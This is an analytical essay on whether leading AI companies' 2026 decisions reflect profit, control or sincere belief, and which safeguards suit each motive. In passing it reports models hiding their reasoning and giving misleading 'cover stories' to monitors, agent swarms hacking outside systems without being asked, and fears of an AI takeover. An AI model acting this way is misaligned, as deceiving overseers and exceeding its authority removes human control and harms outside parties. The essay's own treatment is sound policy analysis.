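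A company that cared only about profit would probably have accepted the terms. The contract was small for Anthropic, but the threatened label could cost it much more. Anthropic's finance chief later told a court that the government's actions could cut the company's 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Revenue kept rising, but Anthropic could not have counted on that in February.

A desire for control is a more serious alternative to belief as an explanation here. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the talks, accused Amodei of wanting to control the military personally. Anthropic did claim a veto over some of an elected government's uses of its product, but the veto was narrow. The military already used Claude for intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations, and Amodei objected to autonomous weapons mainly because current models were too unreliable to run them. Someone who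 wanted power over the military would probably have asked for more than two exceptions.

Altman said that week that OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits, but then announced an OpenAI agreement with the Pentagon hours after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. The contract allowed use for all lawful purposes, though OpenAI said existing law, technical safeguards and its own staff would enforce the same limits. After several days of criticism, Altman admitted that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added explicit language against surveillance of Americans.

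Either profit or rivalry would have led OpenAI to take the business a competitor had just lost. Altman said he wanted to calm the dispute, and he asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every lab. That may be true, and it would make the deal consistent with a belief in limits. But OpenAI strengthened the wording only after people complained, which suggests that signing quickly had mattered more to it than getting the limits right.

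### Anthropic's safety promise

On February 24, three days before the Pentagon's deadline, Anthropic published a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. The new version dropped a promise in the original 2023 policy to pause training if Anthropic's safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It also separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and added regular public reports on risk. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told *Time* that it made little sense to keep such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

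Profit predicts this revision, because Anthropic would have lost customers if it had paused. A desire for control predicts it too, since the company now has more freedom to decide. Belief could have led to either choice. People who think a lab should never train a model it can't make safe would have kept the promise, while people who think a careful lab has to stay at the frontier would have dropped it. Anthropic gave roughly the second reason, arguing that if careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic lost some trust but no revenue by making the revision, so it is poor evidence that belief of any kind motivated the decision.

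This decision is unusually easy to compare with the one in the Pentagon dispute, because the same people made both in the same week. In the dispute they risked a great deal of revenue for a principle, but here they gave up a principle that might have made them fall behind their competitors.

### Restricting Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not sell the model to the public, because it was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access to selected organizations, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase, so that they could repair their systems first. The program, Project Glasswing, offered up to $100 million in free usage.

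A company interested only in profit would normally sell its best model to everyone who could pay. A company that wanted control would act more like Anthropic did, because restricting the model let Anthropic choose which companies got the advantage. A company acting on belief would also restrict the model, provided that the danger was real. In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

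The sacrifice was smaller than it looked. Nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards. Anthropic may also have lacked the chips to serve Mythos Preview to everyone. Its heavy spending on short-notice compute that summer suggests that demand exceeded supply, and if so, it gave up little by restricting its most expensive model. The announcement was also very good publicity. Belief in the danger still seems to me the simplest explanation, but a company short of chips might have done the same thing without that belief.

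### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing advertisements in February 2026 with Americans on its free and cheapest paid plans. The case is useful because Altman had described advertising as a last resort before there was a decision to defend.

The desire for profit would lead a company to sell advertising. The desire for control would too, though less directly, since a company with its own revenue depends less on investors. Belief could again support either choice. Someone who worried about manipulation would keep advertisers away from a product that people confide in, while someone who wanted everybody to have AI might accept advertising to pay for it. OpenAI gave the second reason when it introduced advertising. It promised that advertisers would not influence the answers or see conversations, and it kept advertisements away from users under 18 and from subjects such as health and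 politics. OpenAI gave up some income by setting these limits, so belief, or fear of a scandal, probably affected how it introduced advertising but not whether it did.

OpenAI's decision to test advertisements in ChatGPT did the company modest harm. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher there, resigned on the day the test began and explained why in the *New York Times*. Anthropic mocked the idea in a Super Bowl commercial and promised to keep Claude free of advertisements. Anthropic gave up much less potential revenue with that promise than OpenAI would have, because businesses supply most of Anthropic's revenue, while ChatGPT has an enormous number of users who pay nothing. Comparing only what the two companies said about advertising would therefore exaggerate the difference in their principles.

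### Whether to release the strongest models

The most recent case is still undecided. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes debates inside both companies, based on more than two dozen sources. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Researchers told Mills that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

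A company that withholds the world's most capable AI models may be putting caution ahead of profit, but it may also want control, since only it could then use them. The decision might not even cost it much money. Under one proposal, companies would keep the models internal and sell outsiders products for business, science and mathematics. A lab that used a secret model to design drugs could conceivably earn more than one that rented the model to its competitors.

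Stopping training would separate the motives much better, since it would serve neither profit nor control. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The spokesperson said the company might hold back even at a cost, and had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, but employees with direct knowledge of the matter feared that executives would choose profit. Outsiders can't yet tell whether they were right, though a delay to training is the right kind of evidence.

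### The call for pacing

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July letter from AI company employees, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" that a slowdown would need. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so it asked for less than many news reports suggested. Its 1,386 signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, and Shengjia Zhao, whom Meta had hired from OpenAI.

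The signers explained their employers' behavior in the letter, writing that every company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, added that no actor was willing to stop alone. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, because AI had begun to speed up AI development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems without being asked to, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger.

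The differences between the three steps in Amodei's plan matter more for the question of motive than his warning does. Anthropic immediately committed itself to the first, which was to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The second, limits on the pace of progress, required companies in democratic countries to act together, and the third required agreement with authoritarian governments. So the only step Anthropic committed to on its own did not require it to slow down. Amodei also wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

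The other leaders responded within hours. Musk wrote that "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Altman agreed about pacing and also promised independent evaluators, writing that "we will do the same" (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

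Pacing was easy to endorse partly because the idea was vague. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, points out that nobody knows what it would mean in practice. Supporters can therefore promise benefits that might never appear, and opponents can attack supporters for things the supporters don't want.

### What the companies did next

The companies kept releasing models. Sixteen days after the essay, rahulxyz pointed to OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and a biology laboratory that Anthropic was setting up. By mid-November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and Google had released its fourth model in seven weeks.

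Releases in September are weak evidence of insincerity, because the companies had presumably trained those models before Amodei published his essay. Later releases are stronger evidence. But the essay said that progress would "still seem fast" and that pacing did not mean halting training, so even a rapid series of releases doesn't clearly break a promise, and it would be fairer to criticize the promise as too loose to break.

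The companies also kept raising money for compute. On September 29, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Anthropic's listing brought in three times as much in November. By Cowen's test of compute spending, nobody slowed down. But a lab could use the same chips for safety research or for serving existing customers, and data centres take so long to build that much of the capacity arriving this year reflects older decisions. The amount of compute each lab spends on training its next model would be a better measure, but outsiders can't see it.

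On September 29, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed a one-page White House accord that Trump called "morally binding". It called for outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards, but left the companies to regulate themselves. Basu notes that on the same day the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

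Anthropic had begun working with evaluators by the end of November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) appeared and proposed binding legislation. OpenAI then announced what *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes as "at least some form of embedded evaluators". OpenAI also published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested using it to track and limit the pace of progress. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, so it falls as models improve. Labs usually keep such figures from their rivals, so publishing them gave up some competitive advantage.

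### Was it regulatory capture?

The investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, answered the essay by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". He also suggested it might be an "election-season psyop".

Industries often seek regulation to protect themselves, as the economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new major carrier. Carney (2026) argues in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* that "capture" is the wrong word because the companies don't need to capture rules they wrote themselves, but he considers the result just as bad.

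A simple calculation shows why critics are suspicious. If a safety law cost every frontier developer $500 million a year, Anthropic would spend 0.7% of its revenue on compliance, based on its third-quarter sales rate of about $68 billion a year. A startup with annual revenue of $250 million would owe twice its revenue. Anthropic could sincerely dislike the expense and still gain an advantage over smaller competitors.

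The economist Alex Tabarrok argued in September that what the AI companies were doing did not look like regulatory capture, and Cowen, who shares a blog with him, agreed. In the airline case, the Civil Aeronautics Board stopped other companies from flying, whereas a speed limit on frontier AI would restrict the companies that asked for it, and the leader most of all, because everyone behind it could catch up.

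Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made his proposal. Anthropic would benefit if the rules froze every lab in its current position. But Musk also supported the proposal, and he would have no commercial reason to make Anthropic's lead permanent, because his own lab was behind. A chance to catch up would explain his support, but the same rule could hardly offer that and also protect Anthropic's lead. This weakens the charge of regulatory capture but does not refute it, because the companies might still agree on a law that burdened smaller firms.

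Anthropic also had a particular reason not to want a powerful regulator. The administration it was asking to take on more authority over AI had labelled it a security risk, and Anthropic was fighting it in court. A company planning to capture its regulator would normally wait until a friendlier administration was in office.

Alexander argues that the companies' fears are old and widely shared, and that if these plots were real they would be "incredibly dumb". Events in September partly support him, since a company that frightens the public to sell its product risks having the product banned. According to Berkowitz, legislators were begging the Speaker of the House to keep Congress in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced models illegal.

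That reply is more convincing for earlier warnings than for those of September. By then Coxon's resignation had already alarmed people and the midterm elections were 51 days away, so joining the panic could be good for a company's business even if starting it would not have been. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

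### Was it only talk?

rahulxyz reads the call as empty words and finds the same pattern in Anthropic's past. In an interview, Amodei had said that labs shouldn't be racing ahead or building much bigger models than other organizations. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, and it appeared to outperform GPT-4, people who had taken such remarks as a commitment were confused. The post is right that outsiders should not rely on a lab's general statements about restraint.

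The White House accord is a modest test of this reading. On September 29 there was a ceremony and a signature but no binding rules, which was enough for a company that wanted only to look responsible. Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility. Amodei called the accord only "a start", and two months later he asked for legislation that would bind his own company. That is hard to explain as public relations alone, although a company seeking regulatory capture would also have kept asking for a law.

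Safety researchers complain instead that Amodei does not act like someone who believes strongly enough in the danger. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible while trying to negotiate with China. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. If he shared Lifland's beliefs, his conduct would look hypocritical. But he has long said that careful labs can build AI safely and that authoritarian states must not get there first. Someone who believes both would propose roughly what he did, though the proposal is also convenient for a company that sells AI.

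### Will any company slow down alone?

On the third reading, the leaders would like everyone to slow down but won't slow down alone. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), written by a supporter of the July letter, says that the two leading companies are driven by competition and by the need to pay their debts and justify their valuations. O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, writes that everyone he knows who signed the letter is sincere. Both can be right, since a company faces these pressures whatever its staff believe.

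A small example shows how this could work. Suppose a careful lab scores the possible outcomes like this:

| The careful lab's choice | Rivals slow down | Rivals keep racing |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 10 | 0 |
| Keep racing | 7 | 4 |

If p is the probability that its rivals will slow down, slowing is worth 10p to the lab and racing is worth 7p + 4(1 − p). It should slow down only if

10p > 4 + 3p, which means p > 4 ÷ 7 ≈ 57%

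A lab that cared only about profit might score racing against slower rivals at 12 instead of 7, because it could take their customers. It would then race no matter what it expected the others to do. We can't tell the two labs apart by Sacks's dare, because both will race as long as a general slowdown looks unlikely.

A company that slows AI development alone could lose a lot of revenue. Anthropic's revenue was growing by almost 50% a quarter. If holding back its models had kept revenue at $17.0 billion for one more quarter, the company would have given up about $8.5 billion, more than 40 times the maximum value of its Pentagon contract. It would also have fallen behind competitors, perhaps permanently.

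Amodei also argues for waiting on legal grounds, writing that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support, presumably because competitors who agree to limit their output can break antitrust law. That is a good reason for the labs to ask for the government's help with an agreement, but it doesn't explain why one lab can't slow down on its own. Doing so is legal, and until February, Anthropic had promised to do it in some circumstances.

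A lab that wants a general slowdown needs a way to check that its rivals are complying and should be willing to be checked first, while a lab that plans to cheat should resist verification or offer evaluators less than it promised. Anthropic's early start with evaluators therefore favors the third reading over the view that the lab's words were empty. OpenAI's partial version is more ambiguous. But evaluators cost little compared with $8.5 billion, and a company might accept them just to reassure customers.

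### The decisions compared

| Decision | Profit predicts | Control predicts | Belief predicts | What happened, and its cost | Explanations that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Pentagon dispute | Accept the terms | Keep a veto | Refuse the two uses | Refused, risking billions in revenue | Belief, perhaps with some control |
| OpenAI's Pentagon deal | Take the business | Take the rival's place | Sign only with firm limits | Signed quickly, then tightened the limits after criticism | Profit or rivalry, with belief weaker |
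| Anthropic's revised safety policy | Drop the promise | Drop it | Keep it, or drop it to stay at the frontier | Dropped it, losing some trust | All except a belief in stopping alone |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Sell widely, unless chips are short | Choose who gets it | Restrict it | Restricted it; sold a similar model nine weeks later | Belief, control, or a shortage of chips |
| Advertising in ChatGPT | Introduce it | Introduce it, to need investors less | Avoid it, or use it to fund free access | Introduced it with limits; some criticism | Profit, with belief affecting the details |
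| Call for pacing | Seek rules that burden small rivals; keep releasing | Slow the rivals | Slow down together, or alone | Accepted evaluators; kept releasing models | Belief in slowing together, or profit |
| Withholding the strongest models | Release them, or sell what they produce | Keep them inside | Withhold them, or stop training | Undecided | Too early to tell |

Only the Pentagon refusal clearly goes against profit as the company could have calculated it at the time. Profit can explain every other completed decision in the table, though for Mythos Preview the explanation also depends on a shortage of chips. No decision shows a company giving up its place at the frontier for a belief, and in February Anthropic withdrew the one written promise that might have required it to do so.

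### The limits of this test

A company that gives up a contract can earn the money back in other ways. Claude became the top free app in Apple's US App Store the weekend after Anthropic defied the Pentagon. If a refusal like that brought in a million subscribers at $20 a month, it would earn $240 million a year, more than the contract was worth. Amodei also says that responsible practices attract recruits. He asks people who join Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in adopting it. He means this as praise for the strategy, but it also makes it harder to infer a motive from any one sacrifice. His claim that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or part of its lead is hard to interpret for the same reason.

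The predictions in the table are also less independent than they look, because we already know how most of the decisions turned out. Belief is an especially flexible explanation, since almost anything Anthropic does fits either the belief that labs must never take certain risks or the belief that careful labs must win. A fairer test would set the predictions before the outcomes are known. For the models that Anthropic and OpenAI are now holding back, for example, one might predict that a company that put safety first would stop training stronger ones until it could control those it had, and that a company that put profit or control first would continue.

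There are only seven cases here, chosen because they became famous. Anthropic was at the center of three and took part in two more, while Google and Meta appear only as signers of other people's proposals. As with resignations, sacrifices on principle are probably overrepresented, because a company that quietly accepts a customer's terms doesn't make the news.

Most of the decisions that determine how carefully a company builds AI never become public. Managers choose how much compute the safety team gets, whether a worrying test result justifies another week's delay, and which warnings reach the chief executive. The warnings that OpenAI's executives reportedly dismissed became public only because its models later broke into other companies' systems and reporters investigated what had happened beforehand. If the executives heeded other warnings, those decisions would have left no public record.

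## What each ranking implies for who should be trusted with AGI

Outsiders rarely see how a company makes decisions about AGI, so they need safeguards that don't rely on them watching. The right safeguards depend on the developer's motive. A fine may deter someone who wants money, but it may have no effect on someone who wants to control AGI or who is convinced that building it will save lives.

### Who would press the button

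Mironov's hypothetical button, which brings AGI with a 20% chance of killing everyone, makes the difference easier to see. He doesn't put numbers on the payoffs, so let death count as 0 and life without AGI as 1. Suppose AGI would make an ordinary person's life 10% better, or 1.1. Pressing the button is then worth

0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88

to that person, who would rather leave it alone.

Now suppose that in half of the good outcomes the AGI obeys the leader who pressed the button, and that the leader values this at 3. In the other half, the leader lives like everybody else. Pressing is worth

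0.4 × 3 + 0.4 × 1.1 = 1.64

and the leader presses. Any value above 1.4 for a personal victory would have been enough.

The arithmetic is the same whether that value comes from wealth, control or glory, but the remedies differ. A tax that took 90% of a purely financial gain would cut the payoff from 3 to 1.2, and the leader would not press the button. The tax would not deter a leader who wanted to rule, but requiring ten people to agree on what the AGI does might, because each would hold only part of the control. A leader who wanted glory would have to expect disgrace for pressing too early to be deterred. If the value of money grows roughly logarithmically, wealth seems the least likely of the three to tempt a billionaire.

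A believer might press the button even without gaining more than anyone else. Someone who puts the risk at 2% values pressing at 0.98 × 1.1 ≈ 1.08 for everyone. With these payoffs, pressing makes sense whenever the risk is below about 9%. If the true risk is 20%, neither a tax nor a committee of ten people who share the belief will correct the mistake.

Racing makes all of this worse. If a rival will press the button anyway, leaving it alone is worth only 0.88, so even a tiny personal gain is a reason to press it first.

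Mironov adds age as a motive for haste, separate from greed or ambition. Suppose AGI might cure aging, and that waiting 15 years instead of 3 would make it much safer. A selfish 30-year-old would wait, but a selfish 75-year-old might not live long enough to benefit from waiting. President Trump is 80 and Xi Jinping is 73, so this motive may apply more to heads of state than to Altman or Amodei, who are in their forties.

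### If money matters most

If a company is driven by profit, governments can influence it by changing what is profitable. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay between $12 billion and $17.1 billion to settle accusations that it had knowingly designed addictive products that harmed children, according to Democracy Now!'s *As Meta Agrees to $17B Settlement, Now Is the Time to Regulate* (2026). That is about 20% to 28% of Meta's 2025 profit, large enough to matter to any profit-seeking company. But Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, objected that fines come after the harm has happened.

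Liability works even less well for the largest disasters, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a $1.5 trillion company runs a 1% risk of causing $30 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $300 billion, but the shareholders' expected loss is only

1% × $1.5 trillion = $15 billion

so they would not want to spend $50 billion to remove the risk, although everyone else would want them to. The economist Steven Shavell analyzed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a partial remedy, which is to make AI companies pay extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. Companies would then pay for the risk while they, and the courts, still exist.

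A tax on a dangerous activity, such as using AI to speed up AI research, could make a company more careful, but a tax on all profits wouldn't, because the most profitable plan would still be the most profitable after the tax.

Governments can also use their power as customers and gatekeepers. Ramos, in *Big Tech shouldn’t be writing the rules for AI*, argues that control over access to their markets gives countries influence over how companies deploy AI. But governments can use their influence to loosen limits on AI as well as tighten them, and in February the Pentagon used its buying power to ask for fewer. OpenAI took the business and Anthropic refused, so procurement rules may have the least effect on the companies with the firmest principles, whether those principles are good or bad.

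### If control matters most

Meta's settlement also shows why fines may not restrain someone who wants control. Meta's shareholders all bear the cost, but Zuckerberg keeps his votes. If control is the main motive, it would be more useful to limit what any one person can do, for example by letting independent directors remove a chief executive or by requiring several people to approve changes to a model's instructions. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) also recommends checking models for secret loyalties, since a leader could train an AI to obey one person while it appeared to serve everyone.

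Staff are another check. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes how Google employees leaked information about Project Maven, a military program for classifying drone video, and then signed an open letter against it. Google left the project. But the OpenAI staff who threatened to resign in 2023 used the same power to bring back the chief executive the board had fired. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* asks whether AI companies have been solving the wrong problem by weakening their shareholders, when other groups around the company may exert more pressure. Weakening shareholders also leaves founders with more control, which is a poor safeguard if they are motivated by control.

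### Cowen's preference for a tie

Cowen would like all the leading companies, including Google and Meta, to end up roughly equal in a competitive market. This would restrain the wish for control, since no leader could dominate the others, and would prevent any one company from charging monopoly prices. It would not correct a false belief that all the companies shared, and each could still take risks for profit.

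Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model gives a reason to worry about a tie. In it, the leader can be no safer than its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.2 allows the leader to be 40% safe, while a lead of 0.05 allows only 10%. Cowen could reply that companies would mind losing less if no winner could dominate. If a tie reduced enmity to 0.1, the smaller lead would allow 50% safety, more than the larger lead allowed at an enmity of 0.5. But the leading American labs are already within a few months of one another, and by Cowen's own account their leaders still deeply distrust each other.

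A tie may also be hard to maintain. If AI capability doubles every six months, a lab that is one month ahead has a 12% advantage. If AIs doing AI research shorten the doubling time to one month, the same lead makes its models twice as capable. Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, a podcast episode with Mowshowitz, presents the choice between one dominant developer and several as a dilemma. Cowen seems less worried because he doubts that AI leaders are largely unconstrained, and his preference is much more attractive if he is right.

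### Amodei's proposals for a law

Amodei's proposed safeguards would apply to a company whatever its motive. In June 2026, Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block 'dangerous'* systems that he already wanted governments to be able to stop some AI. His November essay suggests legislation with five parts:

- Companies would have to assess the risks of their models.
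- Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
- Evaluators with the same access as employees would work inside the labs.
- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successors.
- The government would help to set the pace of frontier development, and could block training that was too risky.

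Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. Amodei also says that law-abiding companies should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him on both points but thinks liability alone is not enough because "the incentives do not line up".

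A law like this would restrain profit-seeking and rivalry better than a voluntary promise, because no company would fall behind by being the only one to obey. It would also let outsiders check a believer's estimate of the risk. But it would not restrain the government's own motives. An administration that wanted control could block a critic's model and approve an ally's, and Anthropic has reason to worry about that after its dispute with the Pentagon. Independent courts, published reasons for each decision and a right of appeal would reduce the danger.

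Anthropic's voluntary version is much weaker. The company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 km/h to 85. He supposes that once self-improvement takes off, six more generations of Claude might reach the level that worries him. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days to that process, and six 90-day waits would add 540.

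Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Unlike accepting evaluators, this slows the company down while its rivals continue, so it is better evidence of sincerity. The delay may not have cost Anthropic much so far. Its shares were up about 8% early on the day Amodei announced it, although they could have risen for other reasons.

The law's prospects are uncertain. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes little enthusiasm for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks a bill is more likely to pass after Democrats take control of Congress in January, but President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto it.

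### If belief matters most

Evaluators can test a model more easily than the belief that a careful company should keep building more powerful ones. Outsiders have to ask whether that belief is true and whether the people who hold it would admit it if they were wrong.

In the button example, the answer depends on whether the risk is above 9%, and informed people disagree about that. The median researcher in Grace's 2023 survey said 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel 2026), Christiano, a leading safety researcher, says the risk of an AI takeover within a year is closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if developers go at full speed. A takeover might not kill everyone, and the 9% comes from invented payoffs. Still, sincere people on either side of a threshold like this would make opposite decisions for the whole world.

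Amodei writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This commitment would be a stronger safeguard if outsiders could decide when the evidence required Anthropic to stop. Anthropic may have had good reasons to drop its earlier promise to pause, but outsiders can't rely much on a stopping rule that the company can revise when competition increases.

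### Holding companies to their missions in court

Lévesque compared the companies' legal structures and found that they can't withstand financial pressure on their own, so someone outside each company must be able to enforce its mission. ProMarket's *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose?* (2024) argues that state attorneys general are too busy and understaffed to do this, and that AI companies should give outsiders the power and a strong incentive to enforce their missions. It quotes James Madison, who wanted opposing interests to make up for "the defect of better motives".

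The attorneys general did better than that article predicted. In *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose*, Dorff and Whitmer (2025) were among those who asked the California and Delaware officials to protect OpenAI's mission. The talks that followed left the nonprofit in control, but the officials had unusual leverage because OpenAI needed them not to oppose its restructuring.

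After a restructuring, enforcing the company's public purpose falls largely to shareholders. Under Delaware law, shareholders in a listed public benefit corporation can sue its directors for failing to weigh that purpose if they hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's late November price of about $99, about 20,000 shares would be enough. A charity could buy that many, but the case would be hard to win because courts usually defer to informed directors with no conflict of interest. People who own no shares can't sue on this ground, even if an AI harms them.

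Lawsuits to enforce a company's mission mainly restrain the profit motive, because they are easiest to win when directors have plainly sacrificed the mission for money. They barely restrain a director who sincerely believes humanity will benefit if the company wins. That director can argue that racing serves the mission, and "the benefit of humanity" is too vague for a court to rule otherwise. These lawsuits also do little to restrain the pursuit of control unless the charter limits it.

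### Christiano on OpenAI's board

An independent director can review decisions before anyone sues. Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026 and sits on its Safety and Security Committee. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, reports that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model.

OpenAI could hardly have chosen a director less likely to defer to it than Christiano. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. He said his joining was not an endorsement, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Speaking as a private citizen in his interview with Patel, he argued that labs should pause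 progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

A committee like this can restrain the profit motive when executives want to release a product too early. It has less power over the danger Christiano fears most, because a lab can use an unreleased model to build its successor. The committee also relies on staff for information, so it can miss problems the staff don't know about. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) notes that OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems without its researchers' knowledge.

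The board's defeat in 2023 is another reason for caution. A director could best show independence by delaying a release or resigning publicly, and Christiano has so far had only three months to do either.

### Can one person's character be the safeguard?

In April 2026 *The New Yorker* asked whether Altman could be trusted with so much influence over the future. His character probably matters, because no law can anticipate every decision in a fast-moving crisis, and an honest leader will tell directors and regulators things that a dishonest one would hide. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, may have prevented a nuclear war by correctly judging that a warning of American missiles was false and reporting it as a malfunction.

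But the Soviet Union was lucky in who was on duty, and a safety system shouldn't depend on luck. Outsiders are also unlikely to judge a leader's character correctly, since even Sutskever and Brockman were unsure of Altman's motives. A correct judgment can still become outdated as the leader gains power or when a successor takes over.

A further problem is that several labs are building similar systems, and one reckless leader might be enough to cause a disaster. If there are five labs, and each has a 90% chance of having a trustworthy leader, the chance that all five do is

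0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

which is much too low for a safeguard. Karpf argues that people should take Amodei's writing just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power. He is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, and asks instead whether the industry should police itself at all. Good character is a reason to prefer one chief executive to another, but not to leave either of them unchecked.

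### If a company became more powerful than governments

The pursuit of profit restrains a company because the company needs customers, investors, employees willing to do the work, and courts to protect its property. AGI could weaken each of these dependencies. A company whose AI did nearly all the work would have much less to fear from a staff revolt like the one at OpenAI, and one that could earn a fortune from its own inventions might not need investors.

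The British East India Company shows how much the need for money can matter. By the early 1800s it had an army about twice the size of Britain's and ruled much of India. But in 1772 it had nearly run out of cash and asked the British government for a loan, and Parliament took the opportunity to pass a law regulating it. Parliament had leverage because the company needed the loan and also depended on the British state for its charter and naval protection.

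An AI company today depends on governments in similar ways, because they can cut off its electricity, seize its data centres or stop its chip supply. That could change quickly. Christiano thinks that if nobody slows down, there is about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence capable of overthrowing a government will exist within a year. Fines and taxes don't work on a company that can refuse to pay them, so if he is even roughly right, governments would have to inspect the training of such a system, and stop it if necessary, while they still could.
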